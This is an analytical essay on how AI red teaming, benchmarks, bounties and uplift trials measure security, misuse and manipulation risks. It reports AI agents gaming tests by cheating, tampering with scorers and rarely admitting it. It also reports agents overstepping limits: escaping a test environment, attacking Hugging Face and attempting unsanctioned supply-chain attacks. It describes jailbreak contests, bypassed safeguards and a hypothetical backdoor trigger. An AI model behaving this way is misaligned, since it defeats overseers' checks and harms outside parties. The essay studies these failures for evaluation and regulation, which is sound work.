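Microsoft has run an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. At first the team looked mainly for security vulnerabilities, but it has increasingly looked for harmful content too. Its testers sometimes play a scammer and sometimes an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The team finds the problems but leaves the repairs to each product's engineers.

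The team starts from a possible harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it, so the product matters as much as the model. A language model does no damage by inventing a detail in a short story, but it could do a lot by inventing one in a hospital's summary of a patient's records. The model's abilities also affect which attacks are worth testing. A small model that can't read a certain code isn't open to attacks written in that code, so testing it for them wastes time. Larger models in one Microsoft series followed instructions better, which made them more useful but possibly also easier to jailbreak. A regulator therefore can't assume that a more capable model will pass the tests its predecessor passed.

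Crude methods often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused harmful requests in text, but often complied when the testers put the same requests in pictures. In another operation, the team combined several weaknesses in an application and extracted users' private data. Testers who examined only the model would probably have missed that route, which supports Sinha and colleagues' argument that attackers go through the weakest layer.

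Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests used to compare many models. A benchmark can measure only the harms its designers thought of. When a model gains a new ability, a red team has to work out what someone might do with it, and others can then build a benchmark from the findings. This division of labour is sensible, but Microsoft's account covers its own products, through cases its own team chose. Nobody knows how many flaws the team missed, so the account is better evidence about how to run a red team than about how much protection one provides.

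### The DEF CON contest in numbers

The DEF CON contest had far more testers than any company's team. According to the organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, the 2,244 contestants exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations. The models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), an article for the White House science office, called it the first public event of its kind.

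These totals are less impressive per person, since each contestant had about eight conversations averaging nine messages each. Contestants got 20 points for making a model tell a falsehood about a historical political figure and 50 for making it show bias against a group of people, KQED reported. Someone who wanted to win would look for the quickest points, so the number of successful attacks of each kind depended on the scoring and the contestants' tastes as well as on the models.

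A regulator could learn from the contest that a certain failure was possible, and perhaps that it was easy to cause, since some contestants managed it within minutes. The results don't show how often ordinary users would meet the failure, because ordinary users aren't trying to score points. They also don't show that a failure nobody found is rare. Still, the contest brought in people companies wouldn't normally hire, and the organisers hoped their different ways of speaking and thinking would expose problems that a company's own staff had missed. That is a good reason to hold such contests, as long as nobody treats the score as a safety rating.

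### Guarded and unguarded models

CSET brought together people from universities, government and companies in December 2024, and they agreed that AI red teaming had no established best practices. A red team can prove that a model has a weakness, but not that it has none. Yet people often take a promise to "red-team this model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

CSET suggests that testers who want to know whether a model's safeguards work should also attack a version without them. If they get harmful answers only from the unguarded version, the safeguards probably made a difference. If they get none from either version, the model may be incapable of producing them, or the testers may not be very good at eliciting them. A regulator who saw results only for the guarded version couldn't tell these cases apart.

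CSET also points out that most exercises examine one model by itself at one moment. A hacker's success with a model's help depends partly on the network they are attacking, which testers can't observe by only typing prompts. Developers could learn more by first releasing a model to a small group of users, as software companies do with new features. But most companies publish little about their tests, partly for the good reason that details can help attackers. CSET considers making developers liable for harm their models cause, which might lead them to test more thoroughly, but notes that the harm is hard to quantify and that liability might not make companies more open.

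### Tests that a machine can mark

Automated evaluations can run many more trials than human testers could, but they need a reliable way to score the results. Scoring is easiest when the task is to find or exploit a software flaw, because a program can check the outcome without anyone having to decide what counts as harm. For example, it can check whether an input crashes other software, or whether a model has obtained a secret that the organisers hid on a protected machine.

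The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, used this advantage well. Seven teams built AI systems that searched for vulnerabilities and patched them without human help, in real-world software where the organisers had planted flaws. In the final in August 2025, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semi-final a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average.

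The average cost was about $152 per successful task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts proving a flaw, patching it and correctly assessing a bug report as tasks, so $152 is not the price of a finished repair. The average covers the $359,000 spent on computing and model fees in the final, but not the two years of work spent building the systems. The percentages combine the results of all seven systems, so any one system alone would probably find fewer flaws.

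Planted flaws let organisers calculate what share the systems missed, which is almost impossible with natural ones. But even the count of planted flaws can be wrong. DARPA first announced 70 and later corrected the number to 63, which raised the success rate from 77% to 86% even though the systems had found no more flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. No one knows how many real flaws the software contained, so no one can calculate what share the 18 represent. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found another 83 vulnerabilities in real software, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The systems are clearly useful to defenders, but a regulator couldn't conclude from any of these numbers that the software is now free of serious flaws.

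### A simulated company network

UK AISI tests whether models can attack a whole network. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack does no harm, and has the model find its own way in. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small company with weak defences. UK AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

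GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

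Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to establish a strong ability on this network. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹²), so a regulator can be fairly confident that the true rate is at least 78%. Twelve failures would have supported a weaker claim. A model that succeeds 22% of the time also has about a 5% chance of failing 12 times in a row, so the regulator could be fairly confident only that the true rate is at most 22%, and an attacker who can break in on one attempt in five is still dangerous.

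All 12 runs were on the same network, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do on others. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 notes. Switching off the safeguards was reasonable, because the testers wanted to know what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. But the result doesn't measure what a customer can do with the public version. A regulator would want both measurements, as CSET recommends.

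The NCSC said that organisations should reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The test has limits, but it still supports this advice, because defenders need months to improve a network and other developers may soon have equally capable models.

Different tests can suggest different amounts of progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, describes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and 0% of the "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15%, 17% and 0%. The new model was much better at the first three levels but showed no improvement on Elite challenges. Both models also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, probably because the labels reflect what people find difficult. A regulator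 who set a limit at "hard" would be assuming that the same challenges are difficult for models, which these scores give some reason to doubt.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Automated cyber tests usually check whether a model has the hidden secret, but not how the model got it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 attempts individually. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but they cheated in 37.1% of those passes. Without the passes that involved cheating, the average success rate was 26.1%. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the computers running the test.

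Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, and in a stricter version listed what they must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four cheated more under at least one of the instructions. UK AISI found something similar in July 2026. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models AISI examined took forbidden shortcuts in cyber tests and, when asked about it afterwards, acknowledged less than half the time that it was wrong.

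When a model passes a test by searching the testing equipment for answers, regulators should exclude that pass from their measure of how well it finds vulnerabilities. They should still study the pass closely if they are worried about what the model might do on its own, because the model broke rules and showed some skill at intrusion. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

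The evaluator METR concluded that at least 30% of the tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark were impossible to solve with the vulnerability the model had to use, according to EHO Musings. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on the benchmark. If METR's estimate holds for the version Astra took, a model that followed the rules could score at most 70%, and 42.4% would be at least three-fifths of the highest possible score. The raw score would then understate the model's ability.

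### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark can no longer measure progress once the best models solve nearly all of it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39.0% when OpenAI used a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

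The model may have learned about some of the older vulnerabilities in training, or the new ones may be harder. The two scores alone don't show which. A rule such as "no release above 50% on ExploitBench" would block this model under one version of the test and allow it under the other, so the rule would have to name the version, and someone would have to keep replacing it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer" than it did. If legislators wrote a particular test into law, it would probably be obsolete before the law took effect.

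Testers can slow this down by keeping their questions secret, so that developers can't train models on them. The US government has gone further with a classified benchmark. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are possible, realistic and correctly marked, and the experience with ExploitGym suggests that such checks are needed.

### Tests that need a judge

Marking is harder when testers want to know how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a shared computer and deletes a file that another team is using. A program that checks only the free space would mark the task as a success. Someone has to read the record of what the agent did and decide whether it broke the rules. There may be thousands of long records, so testers often give this job to another AI model.

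The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and publishes the results of 17 benchmarks there. For one benchmark, Gray Swan gave agents based on 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. In one case, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the cheating involved file deletion. Other agents tampered with the software that scored them.

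| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but the order among the best models is much less certain. Faisal notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times and averaged the results over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and nowhere else, would score 0.8%. A company choosing between models at opposite ends of the table has good evidence, but a regulator shouldn't approve one model and reject another over a three-point difference.

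A judge's mistakes also matter most for the models that cheat least. If a judge wrongly flagged one honest run in every hundred, a model that never cheated would score 1%, which is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's result. The same error would hardly change Grok 4.7's score. The AI Security Institute had this problem in its July study, where an AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had already identified. They still treated the results as minimum estimates because the monitor might have missed some cheating. In a separate study, NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its software found, but this check couldn't reveal cases the software had missed.

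Gray Swan keeps its test items private and says it pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers, so some of the companies in its table may be its customers. This possible conflict doesn't make the results wrong, and having independent tests is still better than relying only on the developers' own. Payment-card companies and electricity regulators have had to manage similar conflicts with the auditors they rely on.

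A more basic limit is that Gray Swan chose 25 scenarios, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the millions of tasks that people give to agents. An agent's behaviour can also change a lot with its surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low score for a single agent is therefore weak evidence of how agents will behave when a company runs hundreds of them together.

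Testers can also use AI models to simulate the whole setting, so that dangerous behaviour harms no one. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes such a test from September. The tested model had to complete a cyber evaluation while other models simulated the computers and networks around it. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. All three faced the same kind of simulation, so their rates can usefully be compared, but the rates on real computers may differ. Some models also suspect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

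### What 300 clean runs prove

If a system passes tests on 300 requests chosen at random from those users make, a regulator, or a developer checking a repair, can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. That could still mean up to about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

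| Clean random trials | Failure rate is probably below | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

For a chatbot that is sometimes rude, 300 or 3,000 trials may be plenty. If a single failure could kill many people, no practical number of random trials would be enough on its own. The regulator would also need other evidence, for example that there are limits on what the model can access.

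The trials also have to be independent. If the developer runs 30 requests ten times each, the 300 results may be little more informative than 30 trials, because a model that handles a request safely once will often do so again. The first row of the table may then be more accurate than the second. Any benchmark that repeats a small number of scenarios has this problem.

Tests establish much less when there is an adversary, because an adversary doesn't choose requests at random. For example, someone could plant a backdoor that makes a model drop all its safeguards when a message contains a particular string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a tester who tried random ones could run tests for years without finding the right one. The tester would report a failure rate of practically zero, even though a person who knows the string could make the safeguards fail every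 time.

In a contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to jailbreak 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. For the most resistant model, the success rate was only 0.3%. If attempts at that rate were independent, someone who made 1,000 would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and copy one another. Contestants also differed in skill, and only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke any model. The average success rate therefore understates what the best attackers can do, though it may overstate the danger from most people, who would give up long before 1,000 attempts.

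An earlier contest, which Gray Swan (2025) ran with UK AISI, had a similar average. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4%. The two contests had different models, targets and contestants, so their similar averages don't show that AI safeguards improved only slightly in the year and a half between the contests.

Regulators could account for adversaries by asking how much effort an attack takes, as safe testers do. The door of a safe with the American burglary rating TL-30 has withstood skilled testers using common tools for 30 minutes of working time. A jeweller can compare that time with how long the police need to arrive, without assuming that the safe is impossible to open. A report on an AI model could likewise state that ten experienced testers, with a given budget and a given kind of access, spent 500 hours on it without getting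 past its safeguards.

The comparison applies only until somebody succeeds, because burglars have to spend the 30 minutes again on every safe, while a person who finds a jailbreak can post it online for others to use in seconds. A regulator would therefore also need to know how quickly the developer detects and blocks new attacks. The developer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, its safeguards or the tools the model can use, because the 500 hours apply only to the version the testers attacked.

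## Whether security testing carries over to misuse

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Cybersecurity's methods should suit misuse better than they suit bias or bad advice, because misuse involves an adversary. Testers can ask who that person is, what resources they have and how much effort an attack would take. But the adversary may need only ordinary help from the model, and may do the harm far from any computer.

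### Familiar adversaries and ordinary requests

Security teams rarely try to stop every attacker. A small shop guards against common criminals and accepts that a foreign intelligence service could probably get in. AI developers can make similar choices about misuse. A state weapons laboratory may gain little from a chatbot because it already employs experts, while a teenager with a free account may need more help than any chatbot can give. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A test that recruits only novices could therefore miss the users a chatbot would help most.

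Layered defence also carries over to misuse. Someone who wants to make a weapon may have to get past a model's safeguards, keep their account open, buy materials from a seller who checks customers, and avoid the police. The developer controls only the first two obstacles, but the others may still stop an attacker whom a model has helped.

The idea of an exploit doesn't apply well to misuse, because a chemistry student and a poisoner can ask a chatbot the same question about a failed experiment, and the developer may want the model to answer it. Testers also can't observe the harm. A security red team can prove that it reached the payroll files, but people testing a chatbot can't carry out a bombing to find out whether its plan works. Much of what a chatbot says about weapons is also already in libraries, whereas a stolen password is valuable because it was secret.

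For these reasons, the think tank CSIS wants testers to ask what risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. Its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends naming the attacker, the obstacle the model removes, and how this changes the attack's speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise.

Tests of misuse can measure whether a model is able to help, whether its safeguards hold, and whether the help changes what people achieve. The answers can differ, though people often treat one as an answer to all three. A model may be able to give extensive help with dangerous chemistry, for example, but have safeguards that reliably prevent it. Even if the safeguards fail, the user might have got just as far with a textbook.

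### Dangerous knowledge in chemistry

DualChem is a benchmark that tests models' chemistry knowledge. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published it in October 2026 as the first product of its February 2025 research agreement with CAISSI. The government chose chemistry as the subject. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a set of 600 questions. Chemists with advanced degrees wrote most of them, and other experts reviewed the questions. Each question could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm.

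Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without an AI model and about 48% with one, a large improvement that still left them at about the level of an average model working alone. The test only measured how well they answered questions, and someone who can answer questions about a procedure may still fail to carry it out.

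Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that this surprised her most. She had expected models to refuse more often when they saw high risk and low benefit, but found no such pattern. The models' danger ratings also agreed only weakly with the experts'.

Not all of those answers should count as failures. Scale chose the questions for their legitimate uses, so a model that refused every one would be useless to honest chemists. DualChem is good evidence of what models can do and how poorly they judge risk, but weaker evidence of which questions they should have refused, since even the experts can't know who is asking.

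### Four chatbots and a government tester

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested AI platforms' safeguards in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary released that November, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, then the four most used platforms. GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, one a bombing meant to kill many people and the other an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned each platform to one scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

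The platforms' safeguards reacted every time, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. GAO's testers got around them with common techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but it carried out no attacks and did not validate every step, according to Radar Digital's *GAO* (2026).

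The tests succeeded on all four platforms, which is enough to show that a determined person could get past the safeguards of leading products within a day. The results can't show which product was safest, because GAO concealed which platform gave which result and tested two of the four with a different scenario from the others. In security, a defender who detects an intruder can often shut them out, but suspending an account, as happened in these tests, achieves little if the same person can open another in minutes or go to a competitor.

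GAO also said that the information wasn't new, and that the platforms had put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. This is a claim about uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with other available tools. GAO could have tested it by timing similar people on the same task with only a search engine, but its summary describes no such comparison. The estimate is plausible for planning, which involves a lot of reading and sorting. But an attacker still has to obtain the materials, avoid mistakes and carry out the attack, so the time saved on planning may matter little.

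Automated tests can't be as realistic as GAO's exercise, but testers can repeat them on every new model. For each of 54 models, Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. On chemical weapons, the figure was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries, which might take an afternoon, for an even chance of success against the first model, and about 12 tries against the second.

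Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, so developers may already have trained their models to resist some of them. An attacker with a new method would probably succeed more often than these attacks did.

### What bounties have shown

Bounties can show how much effort it takes to beat a safeguard. Developers also let government experts attack their safeguards, but a bounty can bring in people no agency would have thought to ask. The most detailed public results come from Anthropic. In 2024 it invited outsiders to attack a version of Claude protected by new filters called constitutional classifiers. To win up to $15,000, a participant had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded.

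That version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a less restrictive one and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

Participants in the second contest collectively spent roughly 900 hours for each person who finished, while GAO's testers needed less than 12 hours for each plan. The figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's public challenge covered chemical weapons, a narrow subject for which it had built special filters, and contestants had to pass every level. GAO needed only one plan from each platform, for attacks with conventional weapons. A developer can apparently make one kind of misuse quite difficult while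 leaving others easy.

The 900-hour figure also holds only until someone posts a working method online. Developers choose which results to publish. Anthropic reported its filters' failures along with their successes, but OpenAI required participants in its 2025 biology bounties to sign non-disclosure agreements. If a developer publishes nothing about a bounty's results, outsiders can't tell whether nobody won or somebody won easily.

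### Eight weeks in a laboratory

To find out whether AI helps people do anything harmful in practice, researchers need to give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare the results. Benchmarks and bounties don't show this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. It ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

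The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute if safeguards failed. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

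The main measure, which the researchers fixed in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times it.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the range of uncertainty included no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with AI found the AI less helpful at the end than in the second week.

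AI helped novices much more in tests done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the novices with AI outscored the experts, who had only the internet. A regulator who saw only this study would probably have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

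One popular explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, 56 people with AI seemed to have chosen the right materials but only 12 finished, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage might have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

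Many of the others had failed at a problem they could have solved on paper, and the models had often given them wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. But the 29 people may have been more able than the rest, so correct advice might not have raised everyone to 41%. Still, the reanalysis makes the trial much less reassuring about current models. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They work at SecureBio, as do some of the people behind the reanalysis, so the two articles aren't fully independent.

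The trial has the same problem as the security evaluations of the 1980s, because the product changes before the result arrives. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last session. By November, people were using models that no participant had used in the trial.

### What to compare a new model with

Developers who want an answer before release usually run smaller trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer Reflection, describes one in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared an early version of Reflection's model, Beam, with Kimi K3, which was already publicly available. Participants did no laboratory work, and Reflection says the results were not statistically significant. It used them as one input in assessing how much risk releasing Beam would add.

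Comparing a new model with an existing one makes sense for a single developer, because an attacker who can't use Beam can use Kimi K3 instead. It works less well as a rule for the whole industry. Suppose ten models come out one after another and each gives attackers 10% more help than the last. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the tenth model gives about 2.6 times as much help as the model that came before the first. A regulator would also need a fixed comparison, such as people working without AI. Even that is getting harder to arrange. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on the participants' computers and network, and four people in the internet group still reported using some.

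### What companies catch and what they miss

Developers also publish reports on misuse they have detected, much as security companies publish reports on hackers. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, but it also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that the attackers it caught mostly used AI to do familiar things faster.

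Such reports are the best public evidence that people misuse AI and of how they do it. But some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report lacked the technical details that would have helped other defenders look for the same attackers. Security companies often share such details, and AI companies could do the same without waiting for a new institution.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (20 November 2026) concludes that AI has increased the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks. It gives two examples. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. In June, investigators described an attacker who had set AI agents to test malicious software against security products. The February case supports the view that many defences against misuse belong outside the model, because a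 second login check might have stopped the attacker whatever the AI services did.

GAO reviewed documents, interviewed people and held a meeting of experts, but it took both examples from industry reports, so its assessment doesn't provide an independent count of AI-assisted attacks. The experts told GAO that organisations share too little data and that no widely accepted criteria exist for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence.

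A developer can report only the misuse it notices on its own service. It can't watch people who run an openly released model on their own computers, and it may see only part of a plan if someone divides their questions among several companies. It also rarely learns what happened afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Without knowing how many of those cases involved dangerous people, or how many others OpenAI missed, nobody can tell whether 200 is high or low. A rise in the number could reflect more misuse or better detection.

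Cyberattacks are probably also overrepresented in the record, because they leave traces on computers that investigators can examine. Someone who asks a chatbot about a weapon and then works in a garage may leave none. The absence of rare disasters from the record isn't very reassuring either. Even if there were a 50% chance of one each year, there would still be a 6% chance of four years passing without any.

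In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked GAO what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorism. Neither the chatbot test nor the cyber assessment can fully answer that, because the test shows what GAO's own staff could obtain and the assessment describes only attacks that somebody noticed.

### Broken refusals and likelier harm

Critics of misuse testing object that testers count how often they get past a model's refusals instead of measuring whether harm has become more likely. The objection fairly applies to a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN in late 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and bombings. Eight of the ten were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.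 But a chatbot adds little danger by giving an address anyone could find on a map, and the count doesn't distinguish that from help with the hardest part of an attack. A developer could also improve its score by making its model refuse novelists and history students, without making an attack any harder.

The objection is right about what such counts mean, but the alternative, running trials, is difficult. The laboratory trial took 153 people and a summer, and it still couldn't distinguish a harmful effect from none. Nobody can repeat that for each new model. Researchers also can't ethically test the outcome that matters most, so even the best trials use harmless substitutes.

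Everyone in an uplift trial has been told to try, so these trials measure how AI changes the chance of success, but not how many more people will make an attempt because a chatbot made it seem feasible. If AI doubled the number of people who tried and made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, there would be 2.8 times as many successful attacks, but a trial would detect only the 1.4-fold increase. The test with the fictional 13-year-olds partly addressed this. Only Claude reliably discouraged the would-be attackers, which could matter for a real teenager who hasn't yet decided whether to attack.

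A sensible compromise is to count a bypassed refusal only when the answer would help someone misuse the model. Testers could first use a model without safeguards to find which kinds of help improve people's results, then measure how much effort it takes to get that help from the safeguarded version. Anthropic did part of this in its first bounty. It compared how detailed the participants' extracted answers were with what a model without safeguards would give, but didn't test whether those answers would have helped anyone.

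## Whether security testing carries over to manipulation

Most misuse hurts someone other than the user, but manipulation may hurt the user, and the chatbot may break no rule. Suppose a bank's chatbot persuades a retired customer to move her savings into a risky fund. She asked for advice, the bank sells the fund legally, and nobody has bypassed a safeguard, so whether anything went wrong depends on how the chatbot persuaded her.

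Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as the harmful kind, which bypasses people's ability to reason. A chatbot persuades a customer rationally when it explains an investment fund's returns and risks and leaves her to weigh them, but manipulates her when it invents a deadline or frightens her with talk of poverty.

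A person who is manipulated might have made the same choice anyway, and might even benefit from it. Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore separate the harm in the process from the harm in the outcome. On their view, it is wrong to bypass someone's judgement even if she loses nothing. Their company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), defines manipulation more narrowly as tricking people into harmful choices, which would leave out a trick that did no damage. A red team would need to know which definition to use before it started.

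### What a security test needs

A team that tests a bank's network knows what the bank forbids and which attackers to imitate. It can check whether an attack succeeded, rate the severity of what it found and usually suggest a repair. Testers know much less, and can do much less, when they check a chatbot's conversation with a customer for manipulation.

| What a test needs | The bank's payroll files | The bank's chatbot and its customer |
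|---|---|---|
| A forbidden outcome | A stranger reads the files | Unclear, because customers may buy the fund |
| An adversary | A criminal gang | A scammer, the bank itself or nobody |
| A check of success | The testers have a copy of the files | Nobody knows what she would have done otherwise |
| A severity score | CVSS | None that people agree on, and CVSS would give 0 |
| A fix | A patch | New instructions or more training, with no guarantee |

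The bank would normally hire the red team, but it may gain from the manipulation because it earns fees on the fund. A chatbot could also manipulate people without anyone intending it, for example if its developer trained it on users' approval and users approved of flattery more than candour.

Testers have the most trouble with the lack of a way to check whether manipulation succeeded. They can't tell from one conversation what the customer would have decided without it, and she may not know herself. They therefore need a comparison group, as in the trials of misuse.

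### Fake emails at a hospital

Security teams have long tested one kind of deception by sending their colleagues fake phishing emails and counting how many click on the link. This should be among the easiest kinds of deception to measure, because the employer forbids the click, the testers wrote the email and so know it is deceptive, and software records the result.

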